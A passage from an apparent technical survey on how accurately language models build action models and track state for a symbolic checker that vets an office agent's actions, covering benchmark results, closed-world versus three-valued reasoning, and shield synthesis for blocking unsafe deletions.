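F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of what the language model wrote that is also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the language model wrote:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the move action omits the precondition that the door is open, it still has four of its five preconditions and no wrong ones. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89, which is high even though the action would allow the robot to move through a locked door.

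Two extractors can get the same F1 score even when only one of their models leads to the right verdict. Deleting old_reports has three effects that matter to the office: the folder disappears, the disk has more space, and the payroll report stops working. Suppose one extractor omits only the disk space and another omits only the payroll report. Both get an F1 of 0.8 on effects, but the checker correctly refuses the deletion with the first extractor's model and wrongly approves it with the second's.

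Test plans can also miss side effects. The benchmark in *PDDLCoder* (2026) runs the plans produced from a generated model. It does not claim that the model is equivalent to the original, since a description can have several valid encodings. This is sensible for planning, but if the test goal is to free disk space, a plan that deletes old_reports passes without any check on the payroll report.

F1 can also be much higher than plan success. In *PSALM-V*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write action models for three simulated environments in a single round. Their F1 scores ranged from 68 to 88 percent, but plans based on these models never succeeded in the household and kitchen environments, and succeeded at most 34 percent of the time in the third, a simple combat game. One missing precondition can spoil every plan that uses the action while barely lowering an F1 score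 averaged over many preconditions. The PSALM-V method tries actions and revises the model after failures, which raised F1 to between 91 and 100 percent and success to between 74 and 100 percent. It also corrects the description of the starting state, so better action models may not explain the whole improvement.

### Five models, 44 scenarios

The most informative recent study is by Djaffal and colleagues, who wrote 44 scenarios: 10 toy worlds for testing their own scoring, 9 games, 11 situations in which several parties have different interests, and 14 culturally sensitive situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash turned the descriptions into formal games, which list the players, the possible states, what each player can do and observe, and how likely each next state is. The main results cover 410 first attempts.

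The nine games are the ones on which all but one of the 135 outputs passed the mechanical audit but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366, and half the outputs scored below 0.18. This F1 compares how each game can unfold over its first three moves. A program first matches up players, states and actions, so different names cost nothing. The researchers use "coverage" for the share of the reference that an output reproduces, which is recall under another name:

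| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Games: exact matches | Situations: coverage | Situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 of 27 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 of 27 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 of 27 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

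On games, all five models had higher coverage than precision, which means their errors were mostly additions rather than omissions. Some additions were plain mistakes. The rules of one game allow two levels of bid and explicitly forbid inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 allowed four, which gave the players strategies that the real game doesn't have. Its version grew to 101 states and scored 0.04.

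Other additions may be harmless. The ranking is one reason to suspect this, because Llama 3.3, by far the oldest of the five, has the most exact matches and Claude Opus 5 the fewest. The toy worlds are another. Djaffal and colleagues wrote those ten action models by hand to check their scoring, and three of them still scored only 0.68 to 0.78. These three split events more finely than the reference did, and the researchers concluded that their measure penalises finer detail even when nothing is lost. Agreement also depended more on the game than on the language model. It averaged about 0.1 on the two hardest games and above 0.6 on the two easiest, which suggests that some games have several reasonable formalisations.

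An F1 of 0.366 therefore means that two competent modellers can produce quite different action models from the same page of rules, not that the output was 63 percent wrong. A checker will get only one of those action models. Output also varies when the modeller stays the same. Djaffal and colleagues sent each game to each language model three times with an identical prompt, and all three outputs matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations.

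The researchers switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for the games. With reasoning on, the invented bids might well have disappeared, since the prompt excluded them. The differences in detail would probably have remained, because they are not mistakes.

### Omissions in open-ended situations

The eleven situations include scarce resources, safety trade-offs and limits of authority, so they are closer to office work than the games are. On these situations, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 always produced output that passed the audit. The other three models failed in roughly four attempts out of ten.

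The balance between additions and omissions also reversed. Four of the five language models now wrote little that was unsupported (high precision) but left out most of what the reference contained (low coverage). GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the five on games, reproduced about a fifth of the reference.

The two halves of the table use slightly different measures. No situation has a single correct model, so Djaffal and colleagues derived the references from their own criteria and compared counts of features instead of tracing moves. But they also applied a feature count to the games, where coverage was between 0.78 and 0.94. The change of measure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall to between 0.21 and 0.38 for the situations, though the fall could still partly reflect the criteria the researchers chose.

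Simpler counts support the same conclusion. On average, the generated models had 30 to 77 percent of the required number of players, depending on the situation. A person can also appear in a model as part of the state, so a model with too few players has not necessarily left anyone out. Only 1 of 11 valid models from GPT-5.6 Sol gave any player a choice between actions. None of Llama's eight valid models went beyond a single step.

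In the office example, a model with only one step would pass a syntax check, even though it would end before payday. So would a model in which nobody has a choice, even though it could not represent the accountant deciding to open old_reports.

Claude Opus 5 was again the exception. It covered 72 percent of the reference and added a good deal that was not in it. Including too much is probably better for an ethical check, because a reader can delete an unnecessary state but may never notice that one is missing. It also gave Claude the lowest score on games, so an office that chose its extractor by game F1 could easily choose the wrong one for this purpose.

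Djaffal and colleagues also ran an automated checklist of what each model should include or avoid. All 135 game models passed, including the one with the invented bids and the one that failed the mechanical audit. Nobody has yet compared the checklist with human judgment, and for now a pass is very little evidence that a model is accurate.

### The same complaint in two countries

The cultural scenarios include the corporate dinner in Riyadh and a human-resources robot that receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. Djaffal and colleagues requested models of these situations with the country named and with the name removed. They have both measurements for four of the language models and estimated the missing figure for DeepSeek. When the country was named, agreement with the reference fell for three of the four, by as much as 0.144 for Qwen, and rose slightly for Llama,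 while the checklist scores hardly changed.

They also tried other labels with the complaint. With the label "Crowded India", Llama wrote a world of 8 states in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to punishing the manager in two steps. With "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states. None of the language models used a stereotyped word about anyone, so a filter for offensive language would have found nothing. Yet a rule such as "punish nobody before a review" could produce different results in the two worlds, because the review might exist in only one of them.

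That would be alarming if the label caused the difference, but this experiment cannot establish that it did. The experiment took only one sample for each combination of language model, scenario and label, using a setting that adds randomness. The language models had already given different answers to identical requests about games, so a second attempt with the same label might have differed just as much. Djaffal and colleagues call the finding preliminary and plan to have people judge, without seeing the labels, which differences the scenario justifies.

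### What the 2025 baseline got wrong

Hu and colleagues tested 16 language models on 101 worlds and set aside two more as worked examples. The scores come from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The error analysis is more useful because it examines errors in individual preconditions and effects.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, produced PDDL that parsed in 72.3 percent of cases. It scored 57.6 percent on preconditions and 58.8 percent on effects. After three rounds of correction using the parser's error messages, 89.1 percent parsed, and the two scores rose to 65.0 and 67.3 percent.

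These F1 scores seem to count any output that doesn't parse as zero. If so, the first-attempt outputs that did parse averaged about 80 percent on preconditions (57.6 / 72.3). Corrections made another 16.8 percent of the outputs parse but added only 7.4 points to the precondition score, so those outputs would have averaged roughly 44 percent. Correcting the syntax removes the user's most obvious sign that these action models are bad.

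To find out what was going wrong, the researchers went through 101 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hand, this time with two worked examples in the prompt. They judged 24 correct. Another 12 had syntax errors and 65 had errors of meaning, often several at once:

| Error of meaning | Share of 91 errors |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong preconditions | 30% |
| Missing or wrong effects | 29% |
| Superfluous preconditions | 11% |
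| Superfluous effects | 7% |
| Contradicting the description | 14% |
| Different wording with the same meaning | 10% |

The last row isn't really an error, which is another sign that comparison with a reference is too strict. The first two rows matter most. Gaps and mistakes in what an action needs or does were more than three times as common as unnecessary entries.

Was the trouble in working out the missing conditions, or in writing them down? Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the short descriptions with detailed ones that spelled out preconditions and effects. All figures are percentages for first attempts:

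| Language model | Parsed, short / detailed | Preconditions, short / detailed | Effects, short / detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4 / 60.4 | 49.3 / 55.3 | 47.8 / 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 / 64.4 | 37.4 / 53.3 | 38.4 / 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4 / 58.4 | 45.1 / 53.4 | 46.7 / 53.5 |

GPT-4o offers the clearest comparison because the same share of its outputs parsed with short and detailed descriptions. Among the outputs that parsed, its precondition score was about 82 percent with short descriptions and 92 percent with detailed ones. Roughly half of its shortfall with short descriptions therefore came from conditions it failed to infer.

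Even the detailed descriptions have gaps. The description of unlocking a door ends with the lock no longer being locked, but the reference action also makes the place open. A language model that copied the English exactly would score lower, and a robot using its action model could never go through a door it had just unlocked. The person who wrote the description presumably thought the second effect was too obvious to mention. People who write instructions for an office agent will also leave out effects they think are obvious.

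A hybrid check could have a second language model look for such gaps, but in early 2025 this was close to useless. Hu and colleagues had a language model and human annotators judge the same generated action models. The model and the annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's κ of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model was right 55 percent of the time and caught 45 percent of the errors. Current models would very likely do better, but someone should repeat the test before relying on one as a reviewer.

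### Feedback fixes the form first

A natural response is to let the language model test its work and try again. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use a team of agents to do this in *AGENT2WORLD*. One agent searches the web for background knowledge, and a second writes the world model. Two more test the model, one by running small automated checks and the other by playing in the generated world. The testers send their reports to the agent that wrote the model so it can revise it.

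With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the results on the 101 worlds improved enormously:

| Method | Parsed | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 45.5% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| One agent with tools | 79.2% | 60.1% | 66.0% |
| Full team | 93.1% | 63.7% | 68.2% |

Most of this gain seems to come from getting more models to parse. Dividing as before gives a precondition score of about 75 percent for the runnable outputs of a single attempt and 68 percent for those of the full team, so the team's runnable models were no more trustworthy on average. The testers probably didn't make anything worse, since the extra outputs may come from harder worlds.

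The researchers' error analysis fits this. Early drafts mostly had errors of form, such as a function with the wrong number of inputs. Successive rounds removed those errors, and more of the remaining ones were about how the world changes. On the PDDL worlds, the final version was better than the first in 14 percent of cases and worse in 7 percent. On a separate set of text games, about 90 percent of the team's games ran, but only 15 percent could be won.

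A more basic limit is that the testing agents write their tests from the same description as the developer, plus whatever the web search adds. A web search can turn up the fact that a locked door blocks a robot, but it won't turn up which folder the payroll report reads. If the description omits that, the tests will too.

In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) changed the language instead. They had o1-preview write in BC+, a formal language for actions with built-in causal laws and defaults, which PDDL is poorly suited to express. In BC+, a modeller can state once that a banana is wherever the monkey holding it is, and every action that moves the monkey then moves the banana. A law of this kind would carry the damage from old_reports through to payday.

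The test problems include McCarthy's variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, such as a boat that leaks or a missionary who can walk on water. McCarthy designed them to test whether a formal model can take in a new fact without a complete rewrite. The language model first lists the relevant knowledge in English, including common sense that the puzzle doesn't state, and then translates it into rules. A solver runs the rules on small test questions, and the language model revises its work. Revision raised the number of programs that gave the right answer from 5 to 15 out of 30. People then fixed the others by hand, with an average of two or three corrections each.

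The remaining errors are instructive:

| Kind of error | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong declarations | 32 | 12 |
| Missing rules | 16 | 12 |
| Rules for constraints that nobody mentioned | 5 | 5 |
| Rules that misstate the problem | 10 | 8 |
| Errors in the question put to the solver | 7 | 5 |

Revision removed nearly two thirds of the declaration errors and about a fifth of the errors in the rules, but none of the invented constraints. In one puzzle, only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and the language model added a rule that the two rowers may not share the boat. In another, the cannibals don't get hungry while a strong missionary is rowing, but the language model left that exception out of the usual rule against outnumbered missionaries.

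Ishay and Lee point out that such mistakes are easy to correct in a language like BC+, where each rule stands on its own line. This is an advantage, but it also helped that everyone knew the right answer to the puzzle, whereas there is no known answer to check against for old_reports.

### Robots in narrow worlds

The most favourable result comes from *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), in which language models turned English descriptions into logical facts and actions with probabilities. A program then computed the best policy, which assigns an action to every state. The three settings were an arm that hands blocks to a person, a factory vehicle that must get past workers, and a robot that carries balls between rooms. GPT-4o's output was correct in 13 of 15 cases and GPT-5-mini's in all 15. GPT-4o's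 errors were slips that an expert could spot at once, such as writing `ball3` for `ball3_position`. In a trial with a real arm, all four participants managed to build the structure.

This is serious evidence that language models can write action models, but the test conditions were favorable. The prompts contained worked examples, some of them very close to the block and vehicle tests, and examples of mistakes to avoid. The descriptions supplied the probabilities, which the language model could not infer, and the method has an expert check each result. Most importantly, a domain expert had already decided what mattered. The vehicle had two or three possible actions, and nothing outside the description could go wrong.

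*A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested several language models, including GPT-5 mini, and got nearly the opposite result. The tasks look just as simple, such as putting some boxes on a small surface or moving one box that is blocking another. But the language models were given one worked example from a different domain, and had to describe geometry as well as actions. Planning with the models they wrote went badly in every case. Some of the written models left out the requirement that the robot's movements avoid collisions. Others gave a starting state in which the goal was already true, so doing nothing counted as success. Many of the resulting plans were valid in the generated model but invalid in the real task.

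The difference between these two studies matters more for a hybrid check than either score. GPT-5-mini filled in a familiar template almost perfectly but did poorly when it had to decide what the template should contain. An office could therefore have engineers write the action models for deleting, moving and restoring files once, including all the causal laws they can think of, and let the language model fill in the particulars. This would cover the agent's common actions but be less useful for an unusual command that no engineer had described.

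### Which errors let harm through

None of these studies sorts its errors by classical problem, but most of them fall into place fairly easily:

| Error in the generated model | Classical problem | Example | Likely effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing effect | Frame problem, through the completeness assumption | The unlocked door that never opens | Wrong approval if the effect is harmful |
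| Missing causal law | Ramification problem | A banana that stays behind when the monkey moves | Wrong approval if the chain ends in harm |
| Missing precondition | Qualification problem | Movement without a check for collisions | Wrong approval of a plan whose safeguard will fail |
| Invented precondition | Qualification problem in reverse | The two rowers who may not share a boat | Wrong refusal of a useful safeguard |
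| Missing player or choice | Relevance | Situations in which nobody can choose | Wrong approval |
| Invented option or outcome | None, since the description was clear | Extra bids in a game | Either, depending on whether it looks harmful or helpful |
| Lost exception | Exceptions to rules | The strong missionary who keeps the cannibals calm | Wrong refusal if the rule is a prohibition |

The banana is an illustration of what a missing law would do, as Ishay and Lee did not report that particular mistake.

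Most of the rows that lead to wrong approval are omissions, and omissions were the more common error wherever the language model had to work out for itself what the action model should contain. They outnumbered additions by about three to one in the PDDL worlds, if wrong entries count as omissions, and by twelve to five in the puzzles. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out. Additions were more common in the games, but games, unlike offices, come with a complete set of rules. A checker assumes that an effect missing from the action model does not occur, so the more common kind of error can lead it to approve actions it should reject.

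No study here measures how often this changes an ethical verdict. The 101 PDDL worlds and the puzzles contain no ethical rules for agents, and the robotics studies measured whether plans worked. Djaffal and colleagues included ethical situations but state that they did not measure the effect on planning, or on quantities such as reversibility. Their low agreement scores can't be used to estimate how often verdicts would be wrong, because a model may differ from its reference in fifty states and still lead to the right refusal, or differ only by omitting one person and lead to a wrong approval.

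Researchers could run one checker, with the same rules, on both the reference model and the generated model for a set of proposed actions, and count how often the verdict changes. They would need to report changes from refusal to approval separately from changes from approval to refusal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and the checker judges every action correctly when it uses the reference models. With the generated models, it approves 5 of the harmful actions and refuses 19 of the 950 harmless ones. The verdicts would agree in 97.6 percent of cases, but the checker would still approve one in ten harmful actions.

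## How accurately language models read and track the state

To judge a deletion, the checker needs the current state as well as an action model, and even a perfect action model can lead to the wrong verdict if the state is wrong. Suppose engineers have correctly written a law that the payroll report breaks when a folder it reads disappears. If the extractor records `reads(old_reports)` as false, the law doesn't apply to that folder and the checker approves its deletion.

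To get the state right, a system must read the present facts from messages and command output, update them after each action, and notice which facts nobody has observed. Language models read clear descriptions well. They make more mistakes when updating the facts, but a symbolic program can do most of the updating. Unobserved facts are the most dangerous, because a standard planning model treats them as false.

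### Updating one action at a time

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, had language models do all the tracking themselves, without a symbolic solver. The method has three steps:

1. The model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from a text.
2. For each action, a separate call gives the model the current state and an English description of the rules. The model checks whether the action is possible, then writes out the whole next state.
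3. The model compares the final state with the question.

Wu and Liu tested this on three sets of puzzles. TRAC is about stacking blocks and uses at most five actions. ActionReasoningBench, by Handa and colleagues, has sequences of up to 19. *ACPBench* (2024) asks true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about 13 planning domains, of which Wu and Liu used six. These are some of GPT-4o's results:

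| Task | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|
| TRAC, checking a plan | 89% | 100% |
| ActionReasoningBench, state after moving crates | 74% | 95% |
| ActionReasoningBench, state after moving around a grid | 80% | 53% |
| ACPBench, checking a plan, true or false | 80% | 82% |

ProRAC helped in most of the ActionReasoningBench domains. Wu and Liu think it did badly on the grid because the initial state lists every connection between locations, which makes it long and hard to extract. ProRAC also lowered DeepSeek-V3's average for checking plans in ACPBench from 92 to 77 percent. All these models are old, so the kinds of error they make are more useful than their scores.

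Some of ActionReasoningBench's official answers were also wrong. In one question, a hoist drops a crate it isn't holding, but the official answer is that the whole sequence is possible. The question's 19 actions are in alphabetical order, which suggests that a program scrambled a valid plan while turning it into English. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they found but could not check every question.

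### Classical problems or ordinary slips

Wu and Liu connect the models' mistakes to the three classical problems. A model sometimes changed facts about unrelated objects after an action, or failed to change facts about related ones, which they link to the frame problem. When a model moved a block from a stack to the table, it could overlook that the block underneath was now clear, which they link to the ramification problem. Models also failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were met, or added preconditions of their own, which Wu and Liu link to the qualification problem. They don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred.

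Most of these errors look like ordinary slips. The classical problems concern what a description of actions should contain, and Wu and Liu had already supplied one. Their rules for moving crates include the effect that anything under a lifted crate becomes clear, and a symbolic program with the same rules would apply that effect every time. The frame errors are the closest to a classical problem, since the prompt doesn't list what stays the same. But a program that keeps every fact not listed as changed, as STRIPS does, would not make them.

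A symbolic program would have had trouble with a different part of the same prompt. The prompt lists only one effect of driving a truck from A to B, which is that the truck is at B. A program that copies everything else unchanged would also leave the truck at A. In Wu and Liu's worked example, the language model moves the truck without duplicating it. Replacing the model with a solver therefore removes the model's errors, but also the common sense that made up for the incomplete description.

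One of the errors occurred before any action, when a model recorded that a crate was on a pallet but failed to record that the pallet was no longer clear. In a hybrid check, a general law could supply the missing fact, or a solver could report the contradiction if the model had marked the pallet as clear.

Newer models still make mistakes on long sequences of events. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, complete rules, and a list of events such as repainting a region or sliding objects until they hit an obstacle. The models had to write out the final grid without tools. With no events, they reproduced the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95 percent of the time after one event and 13 percent after 64. An independent error rate of 3 percent per event would be enough to cause a fall of that size. Most wrong grids at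 64 events had errors both in cells that should have changed and in cells that should have ended as they began.

Language models track state much more accurately when they have time to reason. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81 percent of the largest set of Python tasks with reasoning set to high, and on 29 percent with reasoning off. Long inputs also reduce accuracy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models fall to chance on the harder kinds of tracking once inputs reach 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An office agent's log could easily be that long.

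A hybrid check can avoid much of this by having the solver compute each next state and by rereading the disk after each action. But rereading the disk doesn't help with facts that exist only in messages. If the sales manager consents to a deletion on Monday and withdraws consent on Thursday, the extractor has to notice the second message and replace the old value.

### When the model must list everything

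True-or-false questions make state tracking look easier than it is, because the question already contains a candidate answer. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 1,040 open questions, and symbolic programs mark the answers. One task is to list every fact that an action makes true or false, and another is to list every action that is currently possible. On either task, an answer with a single missing or incorrect item scores zero.

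The newest scores come from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, who tested only open models. The last column shows the results for one of them with step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 with PDDL added | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every effect of an action | 89% | 76% | 88% | 76% |
| List every possible action | 44% | 21% | 32% | 39% |
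| Find the first impossible step in a plan | 26% | 56% | 61% | 93% |

The larger closed models of late 2026 would probably do better. The two DeepSeek columns help separate errors caused by missing knowledge from slips. The ordinary prompt describes each domain in loose English and leaves the model to work out many of the effects. Adding the formal rules cut errors on effects from 24 to 12 percent. So roughly half of DeepSeek's errors came from not having the exact rules, which is much closer to the classical frame and qualification problems than a slip is. The rest occurred even with the rules in the prompt.

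In some errors, the model invented an effect of an action. For example, o1-preview answered that a rover would empty its store of rocks by sending data about them to its lander. An ethical checker that accepted such an answer might record a folder as archived when the agent had only emailed a summary of it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried something close to a hybrid design. They had Qwen3.5-27B write a program that encoded each problem and searched its possible states. The search was correct in only 325 of 1,040 cases, though the final answer was correct in all 325. Accuracy on listing effects fell from 76 percent with ordinary reasoning to 13 percent with this method. On the two tasks for which they report failure counts, most failures were errors in the encoding or the search. An office's extractor would have an easier task, because engineers would supply a working solver and the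 model would only have to fill in facts.

### Translating into a fixed vocabulary

Engineers can also fix the list of fluents in advance, so the model chooses from existing terms. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this on 90 goals for video games and standard planning domains. People wrote the goals in everyday English, and more than half came from writers who had never used PDDL. The available vocabulary could express 45 of the goals. For the other 45, the correct response was to explain that the goal could not be expressed in that vocabulary.

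Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly. This is good evidence that models can translate short statements when someone else has chosen the terms. The error that matters most for a checker is writing a formal goal when no correct translation exists, and each model did this for two to four of the 45 goals of that kind. This error was much more common with earlier versions of the prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be impossible to express.

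The office's extractor should also be able to report that a text doesn't fit its vocabulary. Suppose an email reads "keep the old reports until the Danish case settles", and the vocabulary has no term for lawsuits. An extractor that has to choose an existing term might record `needed(old_reports) = false`, since nobody is using the reports. If it could report the mismatch instead, the email would at least go to a person.

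### What nobody mentioned

PDDL normally relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the description of the current state as false. This keeps descriptions short. To describe a disk with three folders, the modeller lists those three and doesn't need to state that other possible folders don't exist.

Suppose the office has added legal holds to its rule about consent. The extractor has read the directory listing and the sales manager's reply, but no messages from the legal department:

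```
CURRENT STATE
  exists(old_reports)
  consent(old_reports)

RULE
  Permit delete(x) only if consent(x) is true
  and legal_hold(x) is false.
```

The state contains nothing about a legal hold, so `legal_hold(old_reports)` counts as false and the checker permits the deletion. This time the vocabulary has the right fluent and the rule has the right exception, but the checker has treated the lack of a message about a hold as evidence that there is none.

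The verdict would reverse if the rule instead required `cleared_by_legal(x)` to be true, because the same missing information would make that fluent false and the checker would refuse the action. Whoever chooses the fluents should therefore word them so that a missing fact blocks a dangerous action. This precaution takes little effort, but it can't protect against an extractor that writes "cleared" without evidence.

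The same assumption is much safer in a maze. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, had models write PDDL for an agent looking for a coin in nine rooms. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. If the agent used only observed facts, an unseen door counted as no door, so the plan could not go through it. Treating an unseen legal hold as no hold has the opposite effect, because it permits the deletion.

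They compared this cautious method with one in which the model guessed the missing connections and wrote them into the PDDL as facts. In some runs the guessing model also received accurate statistics, such as how often one room lay east of another. These are the average numbers of failed attempts per maze:

| Model | Guesses | Guesses with statistics | Observed facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.59 |
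| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.89 | 2.11 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.88 | 2.10 | 0.32 |

Guessing from good statistics took fewer calls to the language model, and a wrong guess did little harm because the agent could try another door. But the models treated likely connections almost as if they were certain. Gemini sometimes put a connection back into the PDDL after observing that it wasn't there. In an office where 98 percent of folders are free of legal holds, a model that made the same error would write "no hold" for nearly every folder, including the 2 percent that have holds.

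DeepSeek's cautious method did worse than the others for a different reason. In 96 percent of its failures, the PDDL still placed the agent in a room it had already left. The planner processed its input correctly, but this one outdated fact made the plan fail.

Agents that store facts for later tasks can also discard the ones that matter. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026), an agent extracts short facts from each finished episode and keeps a fact only if it improves the model's predictions of what happened next. This test works for facts about where the holes are in a frozen lake. A legal hold would probably fail it, because deleting the records works equally well with or without a hold.

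### Leaving a fact unknown, and asking

A checker can use three values (true, false and unknown) instead of two. With consent true and the hold unknown, the condition "consent and no hold" is itself unknown, so the checker neither permits the deletion nor declares it forbidden:

| Evidence about a hold | Closed world | Three values |
|---|---|---|
| A letter imposes one | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The legal department confirms there is none | Permitted | Permitted |
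| Nobody has looked | Permitted | Undecided |

With three values, the agent can also tell when a question is worth asking. If the manager has refused consent, the deletion is forbidden whatever the legal department would say, so the agent has no reason to ask.

The method can be too cautious. Suppose the office knows that a folder has a backup on server A or server B but doesn't know which. Each location is unknown, so simple three-valued logic also marks "there is a backup on A or B" as unknown, and a safe deletion is held back. A program that examines each possibility separately would find a backup in every case. But the number of combinations doubles with every unknown fact, so 20 unknown facts allow more than a million states.

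Three values are useful only if the extractor writes "unknown", and the maze results suggest that a model may write a likely value instead. The office could require every "false" about a protected matter to cite a source, such as a message from the legal department, and have a program change any unsourced "false" to "unknown". A mailbox search that finds nothing should count as a source only if a hold would certainly have appeared in that mailbox.

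If the agent needs to delete 250 folders, it should ask the legal department for its complete list of holds, because asking about each folder separately would soon annoy people. Any folder missing from that list is free of a hold, so the closed-world assumption is justified for holds. Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld developed this approach for software robots in 1994. After a robot lists a directory, it can assume that the directory contains no other files, but it can't assume anything about files elsewhere. The list of holds goes out of date when holds change, so the agent should request it just before deleting the folders, even if it already asked while planning.

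## Shield synthesis: computing which actions to allow

A checker that has all the current facts right can still approve an action that leads to harm later, such as deleting old_reports a week before its backup expires. To foresee such harm, a program must consider what could happen after the action, including events that the agent doesn't cause.

To build a shield, engineers write a model of the environment and a safety property, such as "never lose both the folder and its backup". A program works out, for every state in the model, which actions leave the agent able to avoid a violation from then on. This calculation, called shield synthesis, can take hours, but it happens before the agent starts work. At runtime, the shield looks up the current state and blocks any action that isn't on the list for that state, so it could serve as an exact version of GRACE's Guard.

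In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed shields for hardware that is too complex to verify. One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may have to coordinate with other lights, respond to pedestrians and adjust to the weather, so proving it correct may not be feasible. The shield only has to enforce three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

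A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, which means the shield changes the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

### A game against the environment

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the shield protects an agent that learns by trial and error. The method treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. In the version used in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), the agent picks an action each turn, and the environment picks one of the states that could follow. The agent wins if it never reaches a bad state. Treating an environment such as an office as an opponent makes the shield account for the worst possible outcome, even though the office isn't trying to defeat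 the agent.

Let T(s, a) be the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action *a* in state s. The program starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the agent could be forced out:

```
W₀    = all states that are not bad
Wₙ₊₁  = the states s in Wₙ where, for some action a,
        every state in T(s, a) is also in Wₙ
W     = the set that remains when a round removes nothing
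```

W is the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it in the set, whatever the environment does. The shield allows action *a* in state s if every state in T(s, a) is in W.

If the agent starts in W and takes only allowed actions, it never leaves W, so it never reaches a bad state. The rule is also no stricter than necessary, because a blocked action could lead to a state outside W, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does next.

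Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. A check that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, since the tank would hold at most 96 after that second, but two seconds later the tank could be full with the valve still locked open.

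A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. An LLM agent can write endlessly many commands, so a complete list is impractical, and a replacement might be a command that nobody asked for. Refusing the unsafe command and letting the agent propose another is usually more sensible.

### The folder and its backup

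The folder example needs only four states, because the folder is either present or deleted and its backup is either live or expired. The state in which both are gone is bad. In each turn, the agent either waits or deletes the folder, and then the environment moves. Here are the possible results under two models of the backup service:

| State | Action | If backups never expire | If backups may expire at any step |
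|---|---|---|---|
| Present, live | Wait | Present, live | Present, live **or** present, expired |
| Present, live | Delete | Deleted, live | Deleted, live **or** both gone |
| Present, expired | Wait | Present, expired | Present, expired |
| Present, expired | Delete | Both gone | Both gone |
| Deleted, live | Wait | Deleted, live | Deleted, live **or** both gone |

If backups never expire, the agent can wait safely in any of the three safe states, so W contains all three. The shield allows the agent to delete the folder while its backup is live, because the resulting state, "deleted, live", is in W.

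If backups may expire, the first round of the calculation removes "deleted, live", because the backup could expire while the agent waits. W then contains only the two states where the folder is present, so the shield blocks every deletion.

The two models have the same states, actions and safety property, and differ only in whether the environment can make one particular move. Each shield has a valid proof. If an extractor writes the first model because nobody mentioned expiry, the resulting shield approves the deletion that the second model's shield would have blocked.

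Blocking every deletion is safe but not much use to an office with a full disk. An action that restores the folder would not help by itself, because the backup could expire right after the deletion, before the agent's next turn. It does help if the backup service always gives a warning at least one turn before a backup expires. The model then has a third value for the backup, "expiring", and the shield allows much more:

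| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Folder present, backup live | Wait or delete |
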